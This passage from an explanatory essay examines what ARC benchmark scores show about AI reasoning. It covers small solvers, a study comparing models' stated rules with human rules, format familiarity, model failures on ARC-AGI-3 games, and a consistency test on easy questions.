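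AlexNot and the 2025 winner, NVARC, together scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.0 percent, but on the private set, so AlexNot may not account for the whole difference. The combined score still suggests that the two programs solve partly different puzzles. Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to time series, where it recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy data. So a system can find regularities in physics, as well as in coloured grids, without large-scale training.

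These solvers show that ARC's grid puzzles don't require knowledge of the world, and that a small system can solve about a third of ARC-AGI-2. World knowledge and size may still help. None of the very small solvers has come near the 90 percent that large models reach, and pretraining on text and code may give a model many more concepts for expressing a rule. Small solvers also get some of their concepts from people. Case and Danger wrote core knowledge into AlexNot by hand, and Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for both built-in knowledge and training, so a system that needs more of either to reach the same skill rates lower.

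The small solvers are also specialists. A 76-million-parameter model trained only on grids can't write a letter or play one of ARC-AGI-3's games, and Chollet's measure averages over a range of tasks. The case for doing without pretraining is much weaker on the games so far. All three prizewinners at the midpoint of the 2026 competition used pretrained models with 27 to 31 billion parameters.

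## Does a high ARC score show understanding?

By late 2026, the best systems solved nearly all of ARC's puzzles and games, so they met the standard of answering new cases correctly. But several rules can fit the examples in a puzzle, and a solver can sometimes produce the right grid with the wrong rule. One way to find out which rule a solver used is to ask for it.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) separates performance, a solver's score on a test, from competence, the general ability that the test's designers want to measure. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute first posted the study in October 2025.

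### Asking for the rule

The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in ARC's format. Each puzzle focuses on one of 16 simple concepts, such as above and below, inside and outside, or same and different. The designers intended the puzzles to be easy for people.

Three reasoning models from 2025 took the test: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each puzzle, the model had to return the finished grid and a rule in plain words. In the text version, it received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour. In the image version, the grids were pictures, but the model still had to answer in digits.

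The human answers came from an earlier study. People recruited online saw the puzzles as images, drew the finished grid in an editor and described their rule. The study collected rules only for correct grids.

Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the designers' own and put it in one of three classes:

- **Intended:** the rule fits the examples and uses the concept the designers had in mind.
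- **Unintended:** the rule fits the examples but uses something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear and the others stay. A participant wrote that the top and bottom objects should be removed, and Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

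The grading required judgement. When four graders independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85 percent of the time on average.

The table shows the results when the models received text and could run Python code. The last four columns divide up each solver's correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
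| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but 27 percent of them came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7 percent for people. The human figure is uncertain because many participants gave an unclear rule or none. If we count only correct grids with an intended rule, o3 solved 55 percent of all the puzzles. People solved between 54 and 68 percent, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended.

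### What the shortcuts looked like

Many unintended rules relied on the digits that encode colours. In a puzzle about above and below, o3's rule selected the "largest" colour, because the colour that mattered happened to have the higher digit in both examples. Other rules used a local feature in place of a concept. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude's rule identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top of a solid one.

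We calculate from the published percentages that o3's intended rules led to the right grid in about 264 of 275 cases (96 percent), and its unintended rules in about 76 of 137 (55 percent). Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95 and 54 percent. An unintended rule that fits the examples therefore often fails on the same puzzle's test grid.

This makes a very high score more informative than a middling one. If a model solves 98 percent of a set of puzzles and its shortcuts fail 45 percent of the time, as o3's did, it can have used shortcuts on at most about 4 percent of the puzzles. Otherwise it would have made more mistakes. This estimate is rough because a stronger model may find shortcuts that work more often, and ARC's official scoring allows two attempts at each puzzle. Beger and colleagues did not test any of the 2026 models with near-perfect scores.

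A model's stated rule may also differ from the method it used. In the text version, the finished grid matched the stated rule in 92 to 98 percent of cases, so the rules are a reasonable guide to what the models did. The rules are less stable between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times without Python, each model's rules got the same grade all three times for only a little over half of them.

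The comparison with people has another weakness, since people saw colours and the models saw digits. People given rows of digits might also notice that the largest digit always moves. The researchers accept that nobody has tested this. They argue only that a high score on the digits doesn't establish that a model uses humanlike concepts.

### Why accuracy can be too high or too low

A model can produce the right grid without finding the intended rule, which makes its accuracy too high as a measure of competence. It can also find the intended rule and then make a mistake in the grid, which makes its accuracy too low. The two errors partly cancel out, and their net effect depends on how the model receives the puzzle. In the table below, the columns for intended rules cover all the puzzles, whether or not the model produced the correct grid.

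| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 and Gemini produced the right grid much more often than they found the intended rule. Claude did not, partly because it often returned a correct grid in the wrong format. When the tasks were given as images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

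The models struggled with images mostly because they misread them. The researchers found a visual error in 49 percent of o3's answers, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's. Typical errors were a wrong grid size, an object in slightly the wrong place, or a wrong digit for a colour. A model that reads an 11-by-11 grid as 10-by-10 gets no credit, even if it has understood the puzzle. o3 solved 5.6 percent of the image puzzles without Python and 29.2 percent with Python, which let it use image-processing software to read the grids.

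People make slips too. They got 73 percent of the grids right on average, but for 476 of the 480 puzzles, at least one participant found the solution and stated the intended rule.

### Practice with the format

A high score can also reflect familiarity with ARC itself. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize argued that how well current AI systems reason is tied to what their underlying models know. On this view, developers can reliably automate a task if the model's knowledge covers the field and software can check the answers. Mathematics and programming competitions meet both conditions, and so do ARC's grid puzzles.

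The foundation calls the resulting problem overfitting on knowledge. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Keeping the test puzzles secret exposes this, because a model can't have memorised them. But if the secret puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on many public puzzles can do well on the secret ones without being equally good at unfamiliar kinds of problem.

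The foundation's evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data and recognised the format from the layout alone. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether Google had included this data deliberately, or how much it had helped.

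However, the model still had to infer each secret puzzle's rule from a few examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal it. The foundation accepts this and says that reasoning systems have shown some real fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

A small experiment gives a rough idea of how much the familiar notation helps. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1, but kept the rules and grid layout the same. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on the public puzzles.

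| Puzzles | Digits, average of two runs | Symbols, average of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% |

With the new notation, the model scored about a sixth lower on ARC-AGI-1 and a third lower on ARC-AGI-2. A person who understood the rules would probably lose very little. The symbols may also be harder for other reasons, for instance if the tokenizer groups them awkwardly. The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it is unlikely to have seen much in training, so familiarity with the digits explains only part of its success.

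A small model without any wider knowledge can score well on new ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training only on puzzles of that kind. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 after little more than four hours of computation on one graphics processor. Like the other small solvers, it did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, solving about 17 percent. Combining eight such models raised the scores to 80 and 22 percent.

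Some ARC puzzles can be solved without training on similar ones. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, solved 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. It starts each puzzle with random weights, uses no data from other puzzles, and searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. Its designers did build some assumptions about grids into the network, but its score still means that training on similar puzzles can't be the whole explanation for high scores.

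### How two models misunderstood the games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the familiar format with games, which also give a fuller record of a model's reasoning. In May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below 1 percent. Staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common failure patterns.

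The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus had identified one button that turned the container and another that dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted actions that make sense only in that game. More knowledge can therefore hurt when a new situation looks like a familiar one, much as GPT-4o's knowledge of watch photographs led it to draw every watch at 10:10.

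Finally, a model could win a level without learning how the game worked. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required it to push objects and match their shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Its theory was like an unintended rule in ConceptARC that fits the examples but fails on the test grid.

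The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly and confidently on a false theory. GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses and sometimes named the right one, but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring and then tried ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Tower of Hanoi.

The analysis doesn't report how many runs showed each pattern. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, so the reasoning analyzed came from a special mode that encouraged the model to explain itself. The model may have reasoned differently in the scored games.

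### Were these failures of reasoning?

Critics argue that low ARC scores understate how well models reason, because many failures come from poor perception or memory. Results from the image version of ConceptARC support the point about perception, since models often stated the right rule even after misreading the grid.

The game cd82 is again the best example of the effect of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of the game's six levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in OpenAI's harness, which retained its reasoning. Some of the failures in May that looked like an inability to form a theory may therefore have happened because the model formed a theory and then lost it.

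This doesn't explain every failure in the May analysis. Opus's theory about teleporting was false, and a better memory would have preserved it. Calling a game Breakout was also a mistake of interpretation. And a plan that the system forgets doesn't help someone who wants to use the model.

A model can score low on ARC because of poor perception or memory, so a low score is weak evidence that it can't reason about the puzzles unless researchers have ruled out those causes. Those problems don't explain high scores, which a model can get through practice or shortcuts.

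### Astra's shorthand

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played very differently. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions, with their mechanics written as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. On 96 percent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who tried them.

In a game with a door, such a description might be that the door is open whenever a block rests on the blue tile. A player who knows this rule can predict the result of a move before making it. In cd82, Opus had only separate observations about the buttons.

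The May and September reports show that models improved a great deal within four months, but not why. Both the model and the software around it changed between the reports, and OpenAI has not explained how it trained Astra. The analyses also differed. The May report looked for mistakes and compared the models' reasoning with a known strategy, while the September report describes a striking habit of a successful player.

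Astra clearly gives right answers on new cases, since its official scores come from games that the foundation doesn't publish. There is also fairly good evidence that it gets them for the right reasons. Later levels of a game add new mechanics or require a player to use earlier ones differently, which exposed Opus's mistake in ka59. A player with a false theory would also waste actions testing it, so it would be hard to explain how Astra uses so few actions if its rules were usually wrong.

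Its rules about doors and tiles predict what an action will do next, whereas the probes on Othello-GPT recovered only the current board position. Such rules fit Beckmann and Queloz's idea of understanding as finding a compact principle from which many particular facts follow.

But the rules Astra writes can describe its decisions without causing them. Researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal board and checked that its moves changed too. A similar test could be run on Astra by editing its notes to say that the red tile opens the door. If Astra then pushed its block to the red tile, the notes would be guiding its play. If it kept using the blue one, they would be closer to a description of its play. Astra also scored almost as well with its reasoning effort set to none, which suggests that it can play well without writing out much of its reasoning.

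Astra probably understands many of these games, in the sense that it has found their rules and can use them. But the games are unusually easy to describe. Each follows a few exact rules, so a short list can cover everything that matters, whereas nobody can write such a list for a busy road.

### What ARC leaves out

ARC's designers excluded factual knowledge, so the test can't show whether larger models learn rare facts. A model can do well on ARC without knowing such facts. Cognizant's small model solved three quarters of ARC-AGI-1 without training on any ordinary text, so it couldn't name the city where Dante was born. GPT-3 knew many facts but did poorly on ARC.

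ARC also leaves out most of physics. Some games involve pushing or mirrored movement, but the designers invent the rules, and no puzzle requires a solver to know how fast a ball falls or how far a car slides on ice. A system could score 100 percent on all three versions and still generate videos in which gravity is too strong or too weak, so ARC can't settle whether scaling teaches models physical laws either.

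ARC tests the ability to infer a rule from a few observations and check it against others, which physics also requires. A model that is better at this might be better at science too. But in ARC the solver can verify a rule exactly, because the predicted grid either matches the example or doesn't. Measurements in physics contain noise, and it is often unclear which quantities matter.

ARC Prize expects the results of its games to carry over to practical work. It argues that AI agents will also have to use unfamiliar websites and company software without instructions, and that their failures there will often look just like the ones in the 160 runs. This is plausible, since someone using a new program also has to work out what the buttons do. But the May analysis gives no measurements of agents on such software, so it supports the claim only by analogy.

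### The same simple question four times

A system that understands a simple task should succeed at it nearly every time, even when the details change. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

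The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. A model's ceiling is the share of families in which it succeeds at least once in four attempts, and its floor is the share in which it succeeds all four times. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of individual questions correctly and had a ceiling of 100 percent. Their floors ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent and averaged 85.8 percent. In the weakest model, the gap between ceiling and floor was 80 percentage points.

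Much of the drop from individual answers to the floor is simple arithmetic. If a model makes independent errors, its chance of getting four answers right is

$$0.96^4 \approx 0.85 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.98^4 \approx 0.92$$

for an accuracy of 96 or 98 percent. The measured floors are close to these values. The results therefore don't show that changing the details of a question confuses the best models much more than asking the same question again would. They do show that the errors are spread widely. Since each of these models succeeded at least once in every family, it had the ability each family required but didn't use it every time. In Mitchell's terms, this is mostly a gap in performance and not in competence.

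Perception is again the main cause. Visual questions accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text and symbols, because longer reasoning doesn't help a model that has misread the picture.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd to people. Models would probably score higher on a random sample of easy questions.

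The exam also provides little evidence on whether skill at ARC carries over to other tasks. Its final version contains no families on analogical reasoning, the category closest to ARC, and only four on common sense and basic physics. It does give a reason to look at consistency. ARC's grid puzzles count as solved if either of two attempts is right. A model that got each puzzle right on 80 percent of attempts, with independent errors, would score 96 percent under this rule but get both attempts right only 64 percent of the time. In the repeated runs on ConceptARC, Claude Sonnet 4's grids were consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52 percent of puzzles.

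### Why ARC needs a fourth version

The ARC Prize Foundation says its test series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It does not claim that any of the tests proves general intelligence. Once models close the gap that one version measures, the foundation has to look for another gap. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3, with the provider adapter, about six months.

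Overfitting on knowledge is another reason for a new format. Once models have learned a kind of puzzle, writing more secret puzzles of that kind doesn't help, so ARC Prize concluded in 2025 that designers would have to keep adapting their tests. It followed this reasoning when it switched from puzzles to games, and at first the switch worked very well.

Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, which would presumably ask for something the designers haven't already worked out. That would address a gap ARC Prize named in 2025, when it wrote that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation through efficient adaptation were still science fiction. The test would also be much harder to score, because there would be no finished grid or winning position to compare with the answer.

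In a statement quoted by ARC Prize, Chollet says the series will end, and general intelligence will have arrived, when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This criterion depends on the designers' ingenuity, since they might run out of ideas while AI still has gaps. It also depends on what "hard" means, since the best models can answer a version of every question in Humanity's First Exam but still sometimes miscount mugs.
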